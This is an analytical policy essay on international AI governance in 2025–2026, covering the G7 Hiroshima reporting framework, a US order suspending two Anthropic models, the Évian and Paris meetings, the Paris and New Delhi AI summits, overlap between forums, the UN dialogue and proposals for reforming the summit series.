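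The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 47 commitments in the statement, more than a third of the summit's total. Only eight mentioned any risks. The count gives a promise about training courses the same weight as one about weapons, so it shows the statement's emphasis better than its ambition. Science|Business contrasted the statement's "upbeat tone" with the warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the Bletchley Declaration, which every G7 government had signed in late 2023.

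Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* lists dangers that deserved more attention: theft of model weights, attacks on data centres, AI that speeds up weapons development, and systems that diverge from human goals. It also notes that Anthropic had just placed its Claude Opus 4 model under its second-highest internal safety classification after unexpected gains in capability. AI companies were therefore already dealing with some of these risks when the leaders met.

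### The case for making reports compulsory

Just before the summit, *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) urged Canada to use its presidency to strengthen the Hiroshima code. It argued that no other transparency scheme had the same structure or as much support from governments and companies, especially the United States and its leading developers.

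They proposed that G7 governments require companies in their countries to submit reports, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. A government could use its own compulsory form instead, provided it was compatible with the Hiroshima one. They also wanted a council of people from different fields to assess the reports, publish the best practices it found, advise companies, and suggest improvements to the questionnaire and the code. Without this review, a company with poor risk management could complete the form and receive the same recognition as a careful one.

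If reports became compulsory, the scheme would probably lose American support, and a duty that applied only in Europe, Canada and Japan would miss most of the leading developers. Conditions on public contracts are more realistic, because each government can set them for its own suppliers without waiting for the others. The council would have been easier still, and it would have directly addressed the main weakness of the first reports, which was vague answers.

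Canada took up neither proposal. When G7 ministers met in Montréal on 9 December 2025, they again concentrated on adoption. One of the six paragraphs on AI in their declaration (G7, 2025) is about trust, and there they praised the reporting framework for providing transparency through "voluntary actions by AI providers". They also encouraged the OECD to consider guidance that would help people understand the published reports, though nobody would judge the answers. The ministers mentioned a new toolkit to help small firms use AI responsibly. They did not mention AI that helps with weapons or hacking, or models that copy themselves, although the Hiroshima code covers all three.

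Security work continued at a lower level. In October 2025 the UK government published a statement on AI by the G7 Cyber Expert Group, made up of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. The group encouraged countries to monitor new AI systems, including agents, and to deal with their cybersecurity risks early.

A separate working group of cybersecurity agencies spent part of Canada's G7 presidency on a "software bill of materials" for AI, a list of the components in a product. Germany and Italy led the negotiations, and the list of minimum contents came out in mid-May 2026, according to a declaration by the G7 (2026) working group. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital with such a list can check whether its diagnostic software uses that component. These lists help protect AI products from attack but aren't useful for deciding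 whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

### The Paris declaration of May 2026

France took over the G7 presidency in January 2026. The group's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, with guests from countries including Brazil, India and Kenya, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). "Secure AI" was the first of their four priorities, and adoption by small firms was the second.

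In the declaration, G7 ministers (2026) wrote that AI systems may have design flaws or security weaknesses, and that malicious people may use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also promised a "pro-innovation approach". The Hiroshima code had covered all these risks in 2023, along with nuclear weapons and self-copying models, which the ministers left out. The declaration returned to some of the concerns of 2023 after a year spent on adoption, and added no new ones.

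The ministers commended version 2.0 of the Hiroshima process's reporting framework, launched the day before, and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to risk more coherent. This praise was premature, since no company had yet published a report under the new version and readers had struggled to compare the old ones. The ministers also welcomed the Friends Group's Action Plan.

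The most useful new promise was to start talks on comparing risk assessment frameworks, which would include the OECD and members of the International Network of government testing bodies. One country's testers might rate a model by whether it can break into a practice network on its own, and another's by how much it speeds up a skilled hacker. Both might call the model "high risk" and mean different things, so neither government would know how seriously to take the other's warning. The ministers promised to start the talks during France's presidency, but they set no other deadline and did not promise a common scale.

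They also planned to share methods of detecting AI-made content. France had built an open-source "Meta-detector" that runs several detection tools together. The detector addresses a practical problem with action 7 of the Hiroshima code, under which each developer need only offer a tool that recognises its own output.

### Washington restricts two Anthropic models

Within two weeks of the Paris meeting, the suspension of two frontier models had given G7 governments a more urgent problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models up to that point, on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend them, citing national security (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026). Anthropic said officials wanted to keep the models from foreigners (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*,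 2026). Anthropic shut down both models worldwide without advance notice, though it did not think the restrictions were justified.

The G7 leaders were due to meet in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 15 June. The order had shown the other six countries that their companies and agencies could lose an important tool overnight because of a decision in Washington. The order also affected their security, because the hacking skills that make a model dangerous can help defenders find weaknesses in their own software. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported that wider access would let G7 countries build stronger defences against rivals such as China.

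President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. He wanted controls on dangerous models, but he also wanted allies to share in the decisions and keep their access.

The Hiroshima texts were no help in this dispute, because the G7 wrote the code to guide developers and none of its 11 actions concerns a government that cuts off its allies. Li (2026), in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access*, argued that the debate had gone beyond safety pledges to who may use the most powerful systems, on what conditions, and whether governments can switch them off.

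### What the leaders agreed at Évian, and what they only discussed

The leaders put very little about frontier models in writing. In his closing remarks, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron listed nine statements the leaders had adopted unanimously. None was mainly about AI, though one concerned children's safety online. The agreement on frontier models takes up one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks and opportunities further, including its effects on banks and jobs. They also asked the cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate" and identify good practices, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The paragraph creates no new body and sets no deadline,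 so iTnews' headline, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, somewhat overstates what they agreed.

The more ambitious ideas came up in conversation. On the last day, the leaders held a working session with the heads of about a dozen technology companies. According to Bitter, it was the first time the chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had joined G7 leaders in such a session. Every member country and India also had a domestic AI company there. Bitter sees this as a sign that the other members didn't want to depend on American companies.

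At this lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum for testing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, bases this account on a CNBC report that cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the closed discussion. Constantin adds that Canada supported the coalition.

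American leadership makes practical sense because the United States is home to most of the leading developers, and only its government can easily compel them to cooperate. But Amodei made his appeal five days after that government had taken his models offline. The other countries would have been asking Washington to lead a system meant partly to protect them from decisions like that one. *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) makes the related point that American strategic interests increasingly shape the global rules the companies were asking for.

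The leaders also discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). Bitter mentions later reports of a US-led coalition built around such a programme, and says that Macron expected progress on access within weeks. The leaders' growth statement does not mention the programme or give any criteria for choosing partners.

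Macron told reporters the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share security information. He described the Global Partnership as "an initial structure" and said governments now had to go further. The partnership's 46 member countries decide by consensus, so governments are unlikely to use it to settle who gets access to a model that can break into computer networks.

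| Idea | Status when the summit ended |
|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central banks discuss AI risks | Agreed in writing |
| Cyber expert group shares more information | Agreed in writing, "as appropriate" |
| Cybersecurity agencies talk more | Encouraged in writing |
| Platform of democracies for common standards | Macron said leaders agreed; absent from the growth statement |
| "Trusted partners" get access to US models | Discussed, according to unnamed sources |
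| US-led coalition on rules | Proposal by Amodei and Hassabis |
| International testing forum | Proposal by Altman |

### The chair's statement of 20 October 2026

Macron had planned a ministers' meeting for September to finish the work on the platform. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that he had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries, as warnings about AI caused alarm around the world. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models.

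Japan's communications ministry announced the results the next day. 春夏冬 describes the statement in detail, based on the ministry's provisional Japanese translation. The statement divides the risks into two groups. The first comes from the models themselves, through security weaknesses and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second comes from malicious people who use the models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The ministers also discussed what developers could do to reduce risks at every stage, including before release.

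Loss of control was the main addition since May. The statement also calls for a coordinated approach to identifying risks and sharing information about risks and incidents. For this, the G7 would draw on the International Network, technical standards bodies, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework. That framework is useful for learning how companies normally manage risk, but it can't quickly warn a government about a dangerous model, because companies fill it in about once a year and the OECD publishes the answers.

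The ministers considered creating a high-level group, as one of several options, but did not set it up. Such a group would be better suited to emergencies. Four existing G7 groups might have to respond to one: the digital and technology working group, the working group of cybersecurity agencies, the cyber expert group for finance, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which is part of the foreign ministers' work. If an AI system found a serious flaw in software used by banks, each of the four might know part of what had happened. A high-level group of senior officials from all four could combine that information.

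A chair's statement is weaker than a joint declaration because only the country in the chair is committed to the wording. The ministers accepted the May declaration together, and its text begins with "We". The October statement was France's account of the discussion, so another government could later say that it had never agreed to a particular sentence. Some of the wording reflects this, such as the sentence in which the French presidency recognises the risks and opportunities of frontier models as inherently global.

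The weaker form also lets a chair include a point that one member would have blocked. Loss of control appears in the October statement but not in the May declaration, possibly because some members would not have agreed to include it. But concern about AI also grew between the two meetings, which could explain the change equally well. The United States at least took part in the discussion.

The result was encouraging for Japan because the statement treats the Hiroshima process and the May declaration as the basis for further cooperation. 春夏冬 points out that a new institution would have reopened the questions of who designs and leads it, whereas Japan already runs much of the existing process. At the meeting, Minister Fujii said the process would have to respond nimbly to new risks. The first version of the questionnaire came out in early 2025 and the second in May 2026, so this would require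 a much faster pace.

### The Paris call, and the US presidency in 2027

On 9 November Macron hosted another meeting, in which about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers took part. It produced the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration for governments and companies to sign. The Prime Minister of Canada at first listed six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

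The signatories included four of the seven G7 countries, but not the United States, Germany or Italy. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but that his government, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed.

The Paris call cites both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork, and it is more specific than the G7's own texts of 2026. The signatories agreed to:

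- develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse, misalignment and loss of control;
- publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format;
- share timely information about serious cyber incidents and incidents in which people lose control of an AI system;
- give whistleblowers safe ways to report serious risks.

Developers also promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond the Hiroshima code's main reporting duty, which begins only when a company releases a system. The version on the French presidency's website, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not.

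CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, told reporters that the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, as Stanciuc notes, so two companies could both honour it and still disagree about which models are safe to release. Some of its promises are also tentative. On incidents, for instance, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

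The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. The ministers welcomed this in their May declaration but did not indicate an agenda, and the US government does not seem to have published any plans for AI since. Its record is mixed. It supported the statement on prosperity in 2025, restricted two models on security grounds in 2026, joined the October talks and stayed out of the Paris call. The United Kingdom, meanwhile, wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

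### Can the G7 deal with frontier models without China?

The case for a small group is that its members can trust one another and act quickly. Details of an unrepaired software flaw, or of how a model helped someone make a pathogen more dangerous, could do great harm if they leaked. The seven governments are more likely to share such details with one another than with a rival. The group also includes the United States, where the leading developers are based. The October statement stresses the G7's distinctive role as a place where like-minded governments can coordinate. Its members also agreed the Hiroshima code quickly, in just over five months.

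The events of 2026 offer less support for the claim about speed. Four months after Évian, the G7 had a chair's statement and a list of options. The fastest action of the year was the order to Anthropic, which the American government issued alone. The Paris call also came together quickly, but three of the seven members did not sign it. A small group agrees more easily only if its members want similar things, and the G7 members wanted different things on access to American models.

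China's absence matters more for limiting dangerous models than for sharing security warnings. Allies can warn one another about a flaw in hospital software and protect their hospitals without China. But if they limit dangerous models without China, criminals could use a Chinese model instead, as supporters of inviting China to Bletchley had argued. Bitter describes the legitimacy of a framework without China as the one question Évian left unanswered.

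The G7 could invite China to talks about AI if it wanted to. On 11 June 2026, a few days before the Évian summit, France organised a video conference between the G7, its partner countries and China on economic imbalances. Macron described it as the first of its kind in over 20 years. But he wanted democracies to cooperate on frontier models, partly to keep the technology away from authoritarian governments. It would be difficult to include China in a platform designed for that purpose.

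An equally serious objection concerns countries outside the G7, where most of the people whom AI-assisted attacks could harm live. In October, ministers from Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only the session on young people's safety, while the G7 and the OECD discussed frontier models without them. A "trusted partners" scheme with few places could widen the gap between G7 countries and others. A hospital in Nairobi might face the same automated attacks as one in Lyon without access to the same tools for finding weaknesses first. Fujii offered to use the Friends Group to share the G7's values more widely, but the group's members outside the G7 would still have no vote on the decisions.

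Canada's proposed stability board might meet both objections, depending on its members. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and includes China, India and Brazil. Through a similar board for AI, G7 countries could discuss common tests and limits with countries outside the group, while keeping a smaller G7 channel for their most sensitive warnings. The board would probably take longer to set up than a G7 group, and American developers might be reluctant to let a board with Chinese members examine their models before release.

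## 2025–2026: the Paris and New Delhi summits, and whether the forums duplicate each other

### Paris, February 2025

As the G7 turned from adoption to the security of frontier models, the AI summits moved the opposite way. France called the third summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. People from over 100 countries took part. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, sets six priorities: wider access to AI, openness and trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation.

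Only one short paragraph of the Paris summit's statement is mainly about safety. In it, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. At Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit, but the statement contains no thresholds and no plan to agree on any.

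The practical results of the Paris summit were mostly projects. Nine countries founded a platform to support shared data, open tools and technical help for AI in the public interest. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists them as Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The International Energy Agency took on an observatory of AI's energy use, and leading companies formed a coalition for sustainable AI, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. These projects have little to do with the safety work that began at Bletchley, though governments of countries without a frontier developer may well find them more useful than risk thresholds.

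Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Digital Watch's copy also lists organisations, including the OECD and "PMIA", which appears to be the Global Partnership under its French initials. It is unclear who could have signed for the partnership, since it decides by consensus and two of its most powerful members refused to sign.

### Why the UK and the United States refused

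The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign the Paris summit's declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the UK government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more on national security. The United States gave no reason, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance had warned in his speech to the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions widespread speculation that the Trump administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion.

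RUSI adds that several other countries from the Bletchley process did not sign. Comparing the two lists shows that these were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

The British explanation was accurate about the text, which does not deal with national security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government would disagree with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal to sign could undercut the UK's credibility on AI safety. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it would help British firms work with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

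### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was much bigger. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000 and calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". About 118 countries took part, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*.

The declaration covers seven themes, and under each one governments recognised or took note of at least one voluntary project or set of guidelines. Among them were:

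- a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources;
- a Global AI Impact Commons, to help countries copy successful uses of AI from one another;
- a Trusted AI Commons, which collects tools, benchmarks and good practices;
- a network of institutions that use AI in science.

The passage on secure AI emphasizes technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". It does not mention catastrophic risks, the earlier summits or the commitments companies made at Seoul.

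*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers. *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) reports that Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91. The whole G7 endorsed the text, and so did China, although one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said hardly any Chinese people attended because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union Commission had all signed in Paris but did not endorse the New Delhi text, an awkward gap for the first of these summits held in the Global South.

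The American endorsement was the main diplomatic surprise. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) had told the other delegations, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also complained that too many international forums kept up an atmosphere of fear. Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation if it is voluntary and creates no new governing body.

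The two texts support this reading. In Paris, governments reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and mentioned gender equality and market concentration. The New Delhi declaration omits all of this and includes a phrase about respecting national sovereignty. Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with what its government said in 2025, because the New Delhi text does not address national security or global governance either. A wish to stay close to the United States would explain both British decisions, whatever Downing Street said about the first.

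### Why the agenda widened

Brookings attributes the shift from safety to adoption to many countries' fear of missing out on AI, whether because of cost, regulation or systems that don't fit their needs. The choice of participants also contributed a lot. Most of the 29 countries that have signed the Bletchley Declaration don't have a frontier AI company, and the proportion is even higher among the 89 that endorsed the New Delhi text. Their governments have little influence over how companies abroad test their models, but they can decide whether to use those models in schools and hospitals.

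*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) observes that each summit has largely followed its host's national priorities. The UK wanted to be known for safety, while India wanted to show what AI could do for a large developing country.

The wider agenda gave more governments a reason to attend, but not much power over the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that many people had hoped New Delhi would give middle powers a way to shape AI, and that some of them left with mixed feelings because there was plenty of investment but few firm commitments.

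Safety was still on the programme in New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, and several civil society groups held discussions on testing. According to Brookings, these discussions mostly showed how hard testing has become, since new models outgrow the available benchmarks. Specialists discussed these problems at side events, but governments left them out of the declaration.

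### Where the Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership met the summits

The Hiroshima reporting framework opened three days before the Paris summit, and Brookings describes it as having been "rolled out" there. The timing gave the OECD an audience of ministers and company executives for a questionnaire that might otherwise have been obscure. Governments at the summit could in turn point to companies that had promised to publish something, but they made little use of this. In the Paris statement, they acknowledged the Hiroshima process in a list of other initiatives, but did not mention its code of conduct or ask companies to report.

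The Global Partnership used the Paris summit to meet countries interested in joining. When its Council met alongside the New Delhi summit, ministers named a contribution to India's Trusted AI Commons among the partnership's key projects, according to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026). The OECD already runs a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so it could help fill the commons with material that would have taken India years to collect. In return, the partnership brought its ministers together without having to persuade them to make a separate trip. An OECD panel at the summit also discussed the second version of the Hiroshima questionnaire, which came out three months later.

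A month after the New Delhi summit, the Friends Group cited it in an Action Plan, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published. The summit's declaration names none of the other forums. The meetings therefore helped the OECD and Japan find partners but had no visible effect on what the wider group of governments agreed.

### Who belongs to which forum

The table shows where five countries stand. The EU takes part in all six groups.

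| Group | Countries | United States | United Kingdom | China | Brazil | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Global Partnership, 2026 | 46 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Friends Group, August 2026 | 69 | Yes | Yes | No | Observer in March | Yes |
| Bletchley signatories | 29, with New Zealand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris signatories | 58 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
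| New Delhi endorsers | 89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only a G7 country can be in all six groups, and the United States and the United Kingdom are not, because they did not sign the Paris declaration. That leaves Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, assuming that all five are on the Friends Group's list. Outside the G7, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Spain are among the members of the other five groups.

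Of the three forums, China takes part only in the summits. China and the United States have endorsed the same statement at only two of them, Bletchley and New Delhi.

The summits have grown well beyond the Global Partnership's membership, which is listed in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Of the 29 Bletchley signatories, 21 now belong to the partnership, but 46 of the 89 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration do not. All of the partnership's members except Argentina, Colombia and Türkiye endorsed that declaration.

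Cuba, Iran and Russia also endorsed the New Delhi text, and a declaration that both the United States and Iran can accept is unlikely to restrict either country.

### Which companies take part in both

Companies also have a choice of forums. Bogen and colleagues list 24 organisations that filed Hiroshima reports in 2025. Five of them had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere, another signatory, filed its first report in 2026, so at least six of the 20 signatories have filed Hiroshima reports.

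Five of the 20 could not have reported because they are based in China (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) or the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The other ten, including Meta and Mistral AI, were eligible in 2025 but are not among the 24.

Combining the 2025 list with METR's count of published safety frameworks gives this result for the 20 Seoul signatories:

| | Filed a Hiroshima report in 2025 | Did not file |
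|---|---|---|
| Published a suitable safety framework by December 2025 | 5 | 7 |
| Did not publish one | 0 | 8 |

No company in the table filed a Hiroshima report without also publishing the framework promised at Seoul (bottom left). Companies therefore don't seem to be using the report as an easy substitute for their Seoul promises, even though the OECD's questions do not require them to set risk thresholds. The numbers are small, and four of the eight companies that did neither (bottom right) were ineligible to report. Still, the pattern suggests that careful companies do both and that the rest do one or neither.

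Nineteen of the 24 organisations that reported to the OECD had not signed the Seoul commitments. Most of them, such as KDDI and Hitachi, are not frontier developers and had no reason to sign. OECD reporting therefore covers many companies outside the Seoul commitments, but it adds little information about the Seoul signatories that failed to publish a framework.

### Do the forums divide the work?

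Velasco and colleagues think the summits fill a gap left by the OECD, the Global Partnership, the G7 and the UN, because none of those bodies is devoted to the most capable AI systems. Thirty people wrote the paper, just before the Paris summit. They included researchers from Oxford, Chinese institutes and Google DeepMind, and organisers of the earlier summits attended a workshop for it. People so close to the series had reason to value it, but comparing what each forum does gives their argument some support:

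| Function | Hiroshima process | Global Partnership and OECD | AI summits and their offshoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting norms | Guiding principles and code | OECD AI Principles; policy guidance | Declarations; Seoul commitments |
| Collecting company reports | Reporting framework | OECD staff run the framework | None; companies publish their own safety frameworks |
| Gathering evidence | None of its own since the 2023 OECD report | Policy reports and live data | International AI Safety Report |
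| Testing models | None | None | National institutes, linked by the International Network |
| Convening leaders | G7 leaders | Ministers only | Leaders, ministers and companies |

The division of labour is clearest in work that requires permanent staff. Only the OECD collects company reports in a common format, and only the government institutes run tests on models. The evidence-gathering overlaps somewhat, but an OECD study of farming policy has different readers from a review of research on dangerous capabilities.

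The forums do overlap in setting norms. The Hiroshima code applies to the most advanced models, so Velasco and colleagues overstate the case when they write that no other forum was dedicated to these models. The UK originally intended the summits to cover frontier risks and the existing forums to cover other topics. That division has not lasted, and the forums have nearly swapped subjects, though no government seems to have planned this. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was devoted mainly to adoption and access, and by October the G7's ministers were discussing loss of control of frontier models.

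### Do they let governments choose the least demanding option?

A sceptic would say that the forums produce several versions of the same promises, so a government can join the easiest and claim to be cooperating. Governments evidently saw some risk of overlap, because in Paris they promised to align their efforts, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication", but they then created more overlap. India's Trusted AI Commons resembles the OECD's catalogue of tools, and its Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI, has much in common with the examples that companies and international bodies promised to publish under the Friends Group's Action Plan.

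The number of meetings is a burden mainly for governments with few specialists. Between February and October 2026, Kenya could have sent officials to the New Delhi summit, the Friends Group's meeting in Tokyo, the G7 ministers' meeting in Paris, a UN dialogue in Geneva and an online session with the G7. A large foreign ministry can cover all of these, but a small one may have to send the same two or three people every time.

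The United States is the best example of a government that chooses which texts to endorse. Since January 2025 it has accepted the G7's praise for voluntary company reports and endorsed the New Delhi declaration, neither of which requires much of it. It declined to endorse the Paris statement and, in November 2026, Macron's more specific Paris call.

This does not show that having several forums weakened the result. With only one forum, the United States would probably have refused to join or insisted on a weaker text, as it did when negotiating the Global Partnership's terms in 2020. Having a choice of forums makes it easier for a government to hide reluctance it already had.

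### Is the overlap useful as insurance?

Overlap can help when one forum stalls, as a few examples since 2023 show. When the Global Partnership's members could not agree on their future, the G7 could rely on the OECD alone to develop monitoring for the Hiroshima code. The International Network and the International AI Safety Report both continued after the summits turned to other subjects. When the G7 ministers issued only a chair's statement in October 2026, Macron gathered signatures for a more specific declaration three weeks later.

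But this protection is weakest where it would matter most. If a summit fails to agree on principles, governments can choose from several other sets. If the OECD stopped publishing company reports, though, no other body would have a questionnaire ready. And if governments closed their testing institutes, neither the G7 nor the Global Partnership could take over their work.

The forums also depend on many of the same governments, above all the United States, so a hostile decision in Washington could damage most of them at once. The summits, which include China, offer some protection against this, as does the UN.

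The evidence suggests that the forums divide the work of reporting and testing between them, but that their declarations duplicate each other. The insurance argument holds for the past three years, but it is a poor reason to hold more meetings of the same kind. A second organisation able to collect or check company reports would add more protection than another set of principles.

### What the UN panel and Global Dialogue change

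In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments and others discuss policy. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

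The UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel weaken the summits' claim to be the global meeting on AI. New Delhi was the largest summit of the series, with 118 countries, but the UN drew over 50 more. China is also a full member of the UN, so governments no longer need a summit to include it in talks. The panel could duplicate the International AI Safety Report, though Bengio's team has already narrowed the report's scope to reduce the overlap.

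Supporters of the UN consider it the natural centre of the system. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that governance is becoming fragmented, and that differences between countries' priorities and abilities obstruct cooperation. It calls for a framework centred on the UN, because the effects of AI cross borders and no single country or region can control them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the study for the World Internet Conference, an organisation in Beijing, and its contributors included experts from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax.

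The UN has the best claim to legitimacy, since poor countries belong to it by right and don't need a host's invitation. It is less suited to work that requires American cooperation. In New Delhi, Kratsios named the UN's Global Dialogue as an example of the forums he objected to. A body with nearly 200 members would also struggle to handle secret test results or agree quickly on limits for frontier models.

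The Dialogue therefore competes mainly with broad summits about access and development, like the one India held. It is a much weaker substitute for the small group of governments and developers that discussed testing at Bletchley.

### Proposals for reforming the summits

Velasco and colleagues want the series to keep this narrower role without excluding everyone else, and they suggest splitting each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover advanced AI. Countries would qualify for it on criteria such as their AI capabilities, the developers based there and their experience of regulation, and leading companies could attend as observers. Track 2 would admit many more countries and cover uses of AI in the public interest.

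They name 15 countries, plus the EU, that might belong to Track 1: the G7 members, Australia, China, India, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. All but China and the Emirates already belong to the Global Partnership. Compared with existing forums, Track 1 would therefore mainly add a regular discussion of frontier models that includes China.

They also compare ways of running the series:

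| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Fixed rotation, bidding, regional turns or joint hosts | Regional turns, with Track 1 countries bidding two years ahead |
| Who runs it between summits? | The host, a small core team or an independent secretariat | A small core team that stays on from one summit to the next |
| Who takes part? | The host's guests, a fixed group, a core group with guests or every country | The two tracks |
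| Who sets the agenda? | The host, parallel working groups, three successive hosts or a steering committee | Three successive hosts, working from a shared plan |
| How often? | Every year or on a flexible schedule | Every year, with smaller meetings in between |

At present each host builds its own organisation, and nobody has the job of checking whether governments and companies did what they promised at the last summit. The core team would address this weakness. The OECD could supply a secretariat, as it does for the Global Partnership, but Velasco and colleagues warn that this could damage trust because China is not an OECD member. Relying heavily on the International Network would raise the same problem.

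The two tracks would be harder to introduce. Any criteria would look unfair to countries just outside the group, and a government invited only to Track 2 might reasonably feel second-class. Velasco and colleagues expect this criticism and answer that smaller groups are better at reaching agreements. Bletchley supports their argument, since the smaller group there agreed the testing plan. However, that group did not include China, and a Track 1 that included China might find it much harder to agree on testing.

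They also concede that design matters less than political will, which a core team can't create by reminding governments of their promises.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit at Geneva's Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists its two priorities as the opportunities of AI for prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the agenda and recruit participants. A series of public events called "Road to Geneva" will precede the summit.

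The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It also rules out any sponsor influence on the agenda or political results, which is sensible because AI companies will be both guests and possible donors.

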